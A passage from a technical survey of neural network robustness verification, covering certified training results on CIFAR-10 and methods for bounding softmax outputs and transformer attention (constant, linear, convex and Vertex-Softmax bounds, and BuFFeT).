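| 2021, IBP (Shi and colleagues) | IBP | 66.84 / 52.85% | 48.94 / 34.97% | 25.92 / 17.87% |
| 2022, SABR | MN-BaB | 79.24 / 62.84% | 52.38 / 35.13% | 28.85 / 20.46% |
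| 2022, SortNet (not a ReLU network) | built into the architecture | 67.72 / 56.94% | 54.84 / 40.39% | 25.69 / 18.18% |
| 2024, MTL-IBP | Oval | 80.11 / 63.24% | 53.35 / 35.44% | 37.56 / 26.09% |
| 2025, IBP | MN-BaB | 67.49 / 55.99% | 48.51 / 35.28% | 26.77 / 19.82% |
| 2025, CROWN-IBP | MN-BaB | 67.60 / 57.11% | 48.25 / 32.59% | 28.44 / 22.14% |
| 2025, SABR | MN-BaB | 77.86 / 63.61% | 52.71 / 35.34% | 30.58 / 20.96% |
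| 2025, STAPS | MN-BaB | 77.05 / 64.21% | 51.49 / 35.11% | 30.63 / 22.31% |
| 2025, MTL-IBP | MN-BaB | 78.82 / 64.41% | 54.28 / 35.41% | 35.97 / 27.73% |
| 2026, CROWN-IBP | α,β-CROWN | 76.33 / 60.94% | 49.73 / 34.78% | 30.82 / 22.20% |
| 2026, MTL-IBP | α,β-CROWN | 79.10 / 64.61% | 51.87 / 35.74% | 39.75 / 30.67% |
| 2026, AD-CERT | α,β-CROWN | 79.21 / 65.08% | 53.69 / 35.84% | 40.06 / 28.19% |

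From CROWN-IBP in 2020 to AD-CERT in 2026, the certified accuracy of ReLU networks rose by eleven points at 2/255 but by less than three at 8/255. Tuning and verifying CROWN-IBP better would have gained seven of those eleven points.

At 8/255, none of the ReLU networks comes close to SortNet, which certified 40.39% in 2022. SortNet's architecture limits how much its outputs can change when the input changes, so it needs no relaxation of ReLUs. It falls well behind the combined methods at the two smaller radii. Müller and colleagues also note that each such network can be robust to only one type of perturbation.

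## When bounds on softmax outputs stop being informative

A classifier usually turns its logits into probabilities with a softmax, which gives class $k$ the probability

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}$$

Certifying the predicted class doesn't require bounds on these probabilities. The correct class's probability is $e^{m_j}$ times that of class $j$, so it is the highest whenever every margin is positive. A certified prediction can therefore have a very weak lower bound on its probability. If a ten-class network's margins are all at least 0.1, its prediction is certified, but the correct class's probability is only guaranteed to be at least 0.109.

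Bounds on probabilities matter for questions about confidence, such as whether a classifier could assign a high probability to one of its classes for an image that belongs to none of them. They also matter for transformers, which use softmax inside the network as well as at the output.

### Constant bounds and guaranteed low confidence

Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by $e^{f_k}$ leaves only differences between logits:

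$$p_k = \frac{1}{S}, \qquad S = 1 + \sum_{j \ne k} e^{d_j}, \qquad d_j = f_j - f_k$$

The probability falls when any difference rises. If $l_j \le d_j \le u_j$ for every allowed input, then

$$\frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \ne k} e^{u_j}} \;\le\; p_k \;\le\; \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \ne k} e^{l_j}}$$

For the correct class, $d_j$ is the negated margin, and the negative logarithm of the lower limit is the verified loss used in training.

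If the differences can vary independently within their ranges, both limits are exact, because each is the true probability at one corner of the box, so no other bound can give a narrower range over the whole box. The constant bounds become uninformative only when the differences have wide ranges. For example, with ten classes and all differences between −5 and 5, the bounds on the probability are 0.001 and 0.943.

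Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, used the upper limit to train networks that have low confidence on out-of-distribution images, which come from outside the classification task. Confidence here is the probability of the top class. The method computes an IBP upper bound on the difference between every pair of logits, which gives an upper limit on each class's probability. The largest of these limits is an upper bound on the network's confidence.

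Minimising this bound directly caused numerical problems, because the logit differences have very large upper bounds at the start of training. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore train on a simpler quantity. If $M$ is the largest upper bound on any logit difference and $K$ is the number of classes, the confidence is at most $e^M/K$. With ten classes, this exceeds 1 once $M$ is above $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ and then guarantees nothing, but reducing $M$ still moves the network in the right direction. The loss for an out-of-distribution image is

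$$\log\left(\frac{M^2}{2} + 1\right)$$

The logarithm damps the very large early values, and for small $M$ the loss is close to $M^2/2$. The full objective adds this loss to the ordinary cross-entropy on the classifier's own training images. The radius grows gradually, as in IBP training.

The out-of-distribution images came from a collection of 80 million small photographs, some of which show objects from the CIFAR-10 classes. Training the network to have low confidence on all of them would also lower its confidence on real CIFAR-10 images. One version of the method therefore applies the worst-case loss only to the 80% of each batch with the lowest guaranteed loss. For the other 20%, it uses the same loss at radius zero.

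In one example, this version guaranteed a confidence below 22.7% for every image within 0.01 of a photograph of a chimpanzee, which is not one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. A uniform prediction would give each class 10%. An attack at the same radius caused overconfidence in a network that had been trained without bounds to have low confidence on such images. Bitterwolf and colleagues report almost no loss in classification accuracy, whereas certified training for the predicted class does reduce accuracy. The difference is probably because their worst-case loss applies only to images from outside the task.

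### Linear bounds for attention

An attention layer scores each pair of positions in its input, such as two words in a sentence, by taking the dot product of a query vector from one position and a key vector from the other. For each query, a softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer outputs the weighted average of the value vectors. Later layers depend on these weights, so a verifier has to propagate its bounds through the softmax.

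*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) extends CROWN to transformers by deriving linear bounds for each step of attention. Constant bounds would discard how the attention weights depend on the input, as IBP does at every neuron. Because every output position depends on every input position, the method bounds the attention layers in a forward pass and uses backward substitution for the rest of the network. This reduces the computation in the backward pass by a factor proportional to the length of the input.

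In 2021, Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues rewrote the softmax in terms of differences, as above, so the verifier has one fewer multiplication to relax. According to *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022), they also improved precision by using the constraint that softmax outputs sum to 1. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) restates the linear bounds of both papers in a form that combines their advantages.

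The construction has two steps, one for the exponentials in $S$ and one for the reciprocal $1/S$. Each exponential lies below its chord over $[l_j, u_j]$, as in loss fusion, and above any of its tangents. The tangent at $t_j$ gives

$$e^{d_j} \;\ge\; e^{t_j}(d_j - t_j + 1), \qquad t_j = \min\left\{\log\frac{e^{u_j} - e^{l_j}}{u_j - l_j},\; l_j + 1\right\}$$

The first option for $t_j$ makes the tangent parallel to the chord. An exponential is always positive, so the second option applies when that tangent would fall below zero inside the range.

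Adding up the tangents at $d_j = l_j$ gives a lower limit $\underline{S}$ on the sum, and adding up the exponentials at $u_j$ gives the upper limit $\overline{S}$. Like the exponential, the reciprocal is convex for positive $S$, so the same approach gives

$$\frac{1}{s}\left(2 - \frac{S}{s}\right) \;\le\; \frac{1}{S} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\underline{S}} + \frac{1}{\overline{S}} - \frac{S}{\underline{S}\,\overline{S}}, \qquad s = \max\left\{\sqrt{\underline{S}\,\overline{S}},\; \frac{\overline{S}}{2}\right\}$$

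The left side is the tangent at $s$ and the right side is the chord. Both decrease as $S$ increases, so substituting the chords of the exponentials into the left side gives a lower bound on $p_k$ that is linear in the logits, and substituting the tangents into the right side gives an upper bound.

### Where the linear bounds reach 0 and 1

Wei and colleagues point out in an appendix that the upper bound can reach 1. The two thresholds below give how wide the differences can range before these bounds become trivial. They do not appear in the paper but follow from the formulas above.

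The linear upper bound is highest where every difference is at its lower limit. There the sum of the tangents equals $\underline{S}$, so the bound equals $1/\underline{S}$. If $t_j = l_j + 1$ for every class, each tangent is exactly zero at $l_j$, which leaves $\underline{S} = 1$ and an upper bound of 1. With $w = u_j - l_j$ for the width of a range, this happens when

$$\frac{e^w - 1}{w} \ge e$$

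The two sides are equal at $w \approx 1.75$. If every difference has a range wider than this, the linear upper bound over the whole box is 1, regardless of the number of classes or where the ranges lie.

The linear lower bound is lowest where every difference is at its upper limit, and there it equals $\tfrac{1}{s}(2 - \overline{S}/s)$. This is zero if $s = \overline{S}/2$, which the formula for $s$ selects when

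$$\overline{S} \ge 4\,\underline{S}$$

The linear lower bound is therefore trivial over the whole box when the upper limit on the sum of exponentials is at least four times the lower limit.

Take ten classes whose nine differences all have the same range around zero. The table compares the limits over the whole box.

| Range of each difference | Constant bounds | Linear bounds |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.063 to 0.155 | 0.030 to 0.189 |
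| −1 to 1 | 0.039 to 0.232 | 0 to 1 |

In the first row, the ranges have width 1 and $\overline{S}$ is three times $\underline{S}$, so neither threshold applies. The lower bound falls to zero when the ranges widen to about 1.2, and the upper bound reaches 1 at about 1.75. At a width of 2, the linear bounds guarantee nothing over the box, although the constant bounds still show that the probability is below a quarter.

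The second threshold depends on the sum as well as the widths, so a confident prediction can keep a useful lower bound. Suppose the nine differences all lie between −8 and −4. Their ranges have width 4, so the linear upper bound is 1, which is close to the true maximum probability of 0.997. The linear lower bound is 0.853, close to the constant bound of 0.858. An upper bound of 1 is loosest for a class with a low probability.

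### What the linear form still offers inside the box

A linear bound may be loose at one corner of the box and still be tighter than the constant bound elsewhere. In the first row of the table, when all the differences are zero, the true probability is 0.1 and the linear bounds are 0.085 and 0.133. The linear upper bound is below the constant one wherever the average difference is above −0.20, and the linear lower bound is above the constant one wherever the average difference is below 0.20.

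The linear form also preserves the dependence on the input, which can cancel against other terms later in the network. Suppose all nine differences equal the same quantity $v$, between −0.5 and 0.5, and a later layer computes $p_k + 0.1v$. As $v$ rises, the probability falls at about the same rate as the second term grows, so the exact range is narrow:

| Bounds used for $p_k$ | Range of $p_k + 0.1v$ |
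|---|---|
| Exact | 0.099 to 0.113 |
| Linear | 0.080 to 0.139 |
| Constant | 0.013 to 0.205 |

The linear bounds give a range less than a third as wide as the constant ones, even though they are looser for $p_k$ alone.

When the differences range from −1 to 1, only the linear lower bound keeps this advantage. It is better than the constant lower bound wherever the average difference is below about 0.40. The linear upper bound is worse than the constant upper bound of 0.232 everywhere in the box. It is 0.647 at the centre and falls only to 0.293 at the opposite corner. Wei and colleagues derive the general condition for the linear upper bound to improve on the constant one and note that sometimes no point in the box meets it.

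### Convex bounds

Wei and colleagues showed that much of this looseness comes from replacing curves with lines at each step. Their bounds keep the curves wherever convex optimisation can handle them, which requires a convex lower bound and a concave upper bound. Some parts of the softmax already have the required shape.

The first pair of bounds uses the same exponential and reciprocal steps as before. With $\underline{p}$ and $\overline{p}$ for the constant limits, and $\hat{S}$ for $S$ with each exponential replaced by its chord, the bounds are

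$$\frac{1}{\hat{S}} \;\le\; p_k \;\le\; \overline{p} + \underline{p} - \overline{p}\,\underline{p}\,S$$

The second pair starts from $p_k = e^{-\log S}$. The function $-\log S$ is concave in the logits, so only the outer exponential needs a chord for the upper bound:

$$p_k \;\le\; \underline{p} + (\overline{p} - \underline{p})\,\frac{-\log S - \log \underline{p}}{\log \overline{p} - \log \underline{p}}$$

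The matching lower bound is $e^{f_k}$ divided by the sum of the chords of all the exponentials $e^{f_j}$. A variant first subtracts the logit whose range has the highest midpoint, which helps when one class dominates.

Wei and colleagues proved that both upper bounds are at least as tight as the linear one, and that the log-sum-exp version is the tighter of the two. The first lower bound is also at least as tight as the linear one. For more than two classes, neither pair's lower bound is guaranteed to be at least as tight as the other's.

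The next table gives these formulas' values at the centre of the ten-class box, where the true probability is 0.1. We calculate the log-sum-exp lower bound assuming that the logits vary independently, each over a range half as wide as that of the differences.

| Bounds at the centre | Differences from −0.5 to 0.5 | Differences from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.063 to 0.155 | 0.039 to 0.232 |
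| Linear | 0.085 to 0.133 | 0.065 to 0.647 |
| Exponential-reciprocal | 0.090 to 0.120 | 0.067 to 0.180 |
| Log-sum-exp | 0.097 to 0.110 | 0.089 to 0.141 |

Both upper bounds and the exponential-reciprocal lower bound always stay within the constant limits, but the log-sum-exp lower bound can fall below the constant lower limit when one class dominates. For example, if $f_k$ lies between 7 and 9 and the nine other logits lie between −1 and 1, the log-sum-exp bound is 0.65 at the centre of the box, compared with a constant lower limit of 0.98. The variant gives 0.99 there.

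CROWN needs linear bounds, and any tangent plane to a concave upper bound is a valid linear upper bound. In the wider box, the plane that touches the log-sum-exp bound at the centre never exceeds 0.238, compared with 1 for the older linear bound. The thresholds of 1.75 and 4 therefore come from linearising the softmax in two steps. Linearising only once, at the end, largely avoids the problem here.

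Wei and colleagues' experiments on random logits fit the first threshold. When each logit could move by 0.2, the differences between logits had ranges of width 0.8, and the linear upper bound improved on the constant one. When each logit could move by 1, the ranges had width 4. For low probabilities, the linear upper bound's average gap from the true probability was then at least ten times the constant bound's with 16 classes, and more than a hundred times with 128. The log-sum-exp upper bound consistently had about half the gap of the exponential-reciprocal one.

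They then used the bounds to verify the probability estimates of ensembles of five networks. An ensemble averages the probabilities of its members, so margins alone do not determine its output. The two measures, for which lower is better, were the negative log-likelihood, which is the cross-entropy of the averaged probabilities, and the Brier score, which sums the squared errors in the probabilities.

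On MNIST, the average negative log-likelihood was 0.105 without perturbation. At a radius of 4/256, an attack raised it to 0.407. The linear bounds gave a proven upper limit of 0.726, and the best convex bounds lowered this to 0.690. The improvement is small compared with the remaining gap to the attack result, perhaps because the verifier also had to relax the ReLUs. The linear runs also used the constant limits as extra constraints, which excluded the linear upper bound's loosest values from the comparison. The convex problems took about 92 seconds per image with a general-purpose solver, compared with 11 seconds for the linear ones.

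On CIFAR-10, some of the guaranteed scores were worse than those of a uniform guess, which gives every class a probability of 10% and has a negative log-likelihood of 2.30 and a Brier score of 0.90. The best upper bound on the negative log-likelihood was 2.433 at a radius of 3/256, and the best upper bound on the Brier score was 0.917 at 2/256. Loose bounds are only part of the reason, because the networks were also weak, with accuracies between 28% and 43%.

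The gains were much larger inside attention layers. Wei and colleagues adversarially trained three small attention networks on MNIST and verified them with CROWN, using either the older linear bounds or tangent planes to the new bounds. The table shows the percentage of 500 test images certified.

| Network and radius | Older linear bounds | Exponential-reciprocal | Log-sum-exp | Log-sum-exp, variant |
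|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 4/256 | 74.0% | 83.6% | 79.4% | 84.0% |
| Medium, 5/256 | 30.0% | 62.4% | 69.2% | 71.6% |
| Large, 5/256 | 13.0% | 29.4% | 29.6% | 41.2% |
| Large, 6/256 | 1.6% | 6.2% | 3.6% | 11.6% |

The new bounds made little difference for a small transformer that classified film reviews. At the largest radius they raised the share certified from 26.4% to 28.2%, and at the two smallest radii all the methods gave the same result.

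### The exact answer for independent scores

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, observe that a verifier rarely needs the individual attention weights. During backward substitution, each weight has a coefficient that depends on its value vector and on the later layers, and the verifier needs a lower bound on the weighted average

$$F(s) = \frac{\sum_j c_j e^{s_j}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

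where $s_j$ is the score of position $j$ and $c_j$ its coefficient. If all the verifier knows about the scores is an interval for each one, it can minimise $F$ exactly.

When all scores but one, $s$, are fixed, $F$ has the form $(c\,y + A)/(y + D)$ in $y = e^{s}$, and its derivative in $y$ is $(cD - A)/(y + D)^2$. The sign of the derivative does not depend on $y$, so moving $s$ to one end of its interval never raises $F$. Doing this for each score in turn leads to a corner of the box, so with $K$ positions there are $2^K$ candidates for the minimum.

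Most of these corners cannot be the minimum. If the lowest value of $F$ is $\rho$, increasing the weight of a position with a coefficient below $\rho$ lowers the average, and increasing the weight of one with a coefficient above $\rho$ raises it. At the minimum, positions with coefficients below $\rho$ therefore have their highest scores, and those with coefficients above $\rho$ have their lowest. Once the coefficients are sorted, only the point where the scores switch from highest to lowest is unknown. This leaves $K + 1$ candidates, and one pass with running sums evaluates them all.

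For example, suppose attention covers three positions with coefficients 0, 1 and 4, and each $e^{s_j}$ lies between 1 and 2. The four candidates are:

| Positions with the high score | $e^{s_1}, e^{s_2}, e^{s_3}$ | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 1 | 5/3 |
| First | 2, 1, 1 | 5/4 |
| First two | 2, 2, 1 | 6/5 |
| All | 2, 2, 2 | 5/3 |

The exact minimum is 1.2. The constant bounds put each weight between 0.2 and 0.5, and using the lowest value for each weight gives a lower bound of only 1.0. Requiring the weights to add up to 1, as Bonaert and colleagues did, raises the bound to 1.1.

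Vertex-Softmax gives the highest lower bound that can be proved from the coefficients and score intervals alone, because a valid lower bound must hold for every combination of scores in those intervals, including the one that attains the minimum. A tighter bound needs more information, such as how the scores depend on each other or on the value vectors.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi built this calculation into a verifier called Vertex-CROWN, which uses CROWN to compute the score intervals and lower bounds on the coefficients. They tested it on small attention networks that divide an MNIST image into 16 or 49 patches. The table shows the share of correctly classified images that were certified, so its figures are higher than ordinary certified accuracy.

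| Task and number of patches | Radius | CROWN | Vertex-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 against 1, 16 patches | 0.02 | 73.8% | 91.6% |
| 0 against 1, 16 patches | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| 0 against 1, 16 patches | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| 0 against 1, 49 patches | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| Ten digits, 16 patches | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| Ten digits, 16 patches | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The improvement is large when the task is to distinguish two digits. With all ten digits, Vertex-CROWN certifies almost nothing at a radius of 0.03, a tenth of the radius at which IBP-trained convolutional networks certify most MNIST images.

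In a test on artificial attention problems, Vertex-CROWN also gave tighter bounds on average than the log-sum-exp bounds of Wei and colleagues and ran up to 24 times faster. However, both methods certified a smaller share of the problems as the number of positions grew. With four positions, Vertex-CROWN certified 18.0% of the problems and the log-sum-exp bounds certified 12.8%, but with 32 or more positions, neither method certified any.

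Unlike the linear bounds, the exact solution returns only a number for each softmax, which doesn't show how the softmax depends on the input. It may also combine the worst cases for different softmaxes, even if no single input produces them all. Ordinary CROWN can therefore do better on some problems. For networks with further layers after the attention, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi compute both bounds and keep the higher one for each rival class. On Fashion-MNIST at 0.02, this raised certified accuracy from 5.6% to 14.0%.

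On several small attention blocks, Vertex-CROWN matched or beat α-CROWN and took 0.03 to 0.07 seconds per problem, compared with 1.5 to 3.7 seconds for α-CROWN. α-CROWN did better on a block with a residual connection. In one setting, Vertex-CROWN certified 62.5% of the problems, while branch and bound certified 50.0% with a limit of ten minutes per problem. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tested only networks with a single attention block, so the results don't show how the method would perform on deep transformers.

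Another recent approach, from *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026), keeps some of the dependence that score intervals discard. It represents each softmax output as a polynomial in symbols shared by all the outputs, so subtracting one output from another preserves their common dependence on the input. If ten scores each range from −0.5 to 0.5, separate constant bounds allow the difference between two softmax outputs to fall to −0.193, but the exact minimum is −0.147. The separate bounds can't be reached together because the first output is lowest when the other eight scores are high, while the second is highest when they are low. The paper states that no earlier work treats softmax soundly at the level of sets, which is hard to reconcile with the zonotope-based verifier that Bonaert and colleagues published in 2021.

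### Narrower score ranges

All these bounds improve when the scores entering the softmax have narrower ranges. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, leave the softmax bounds as they are and tighten the bounds on the dot products in attention. Each dot product is a sum of products $pq$, and the transformer verifier of Shi and colleagues bounds each product with one plane above and one below. A second pair of planes is equally valid. If $p$ and $q$ both range from −1 to 1, the two upper planes are

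$$U_1 = 1 + p - q, \qquad U_2 = 1 - p + q$$

At $p = 1$ and $q = -1$ the product is −1. The first plane gives 3 there and the second gives the exact value, while at $p = -1$ and $q = 1$ the roles are reversed. The smaller of the two planes is the best upper bound at every point, but it is not linear. Liu and colleagues write it with a ReLU:

$$\min(U_1, U_2) = U_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(U_1 - U_2)$$

Replacing the ReLU with its usual lower line of slope $\alpha$ gives the linear bound $(1 - \alpha)U_1 + \alpha U_2$, which is valid for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Choosing a plane for a product is then the same problem as choosing the lower slope for a ReLU, so the existing methods apply. One version of the BuFFeT verifier sets each $\alpha$ to 0 or 1 with the area rule from CROWN and DeepPoly. The other optimises the slopes by gradient descent, as α-CROWN does.

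They tested both versions on ten transformers that classify the sentiment of reviews, with 140 verification tasks for each, and searched for the largest perturbation of a single word that the verifier could certify. On networks with one attention layer, the results were close to those of the original method. With six layers, the certified radius grew by a factor of up to 1.8 with the area rule and up to 3.6 with optimised slopes, probably because tighter bounds in each layer also narrow the ranges in later layers.

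The area rule took 1.1 to 1.7 times as long as the original method, and optimisation took 34 to 97 times as long. For the six-layer network on the SST dataset, optimisation raised the average time from 11 seconds to 16 minutes. The optimised version did worse than the original in one of the 1,400 tasks. BuFFeT starts from random slopes. Starting instead from $\alpha = 0$, which gives the original planes, and keeping the best bound found would prevent such losses.

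These tests perturb the vector that represents a word. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the region they certify around that vector may contain few vectors of other real words, so a larger certified radius does not necessarily protect against more word substitutions.
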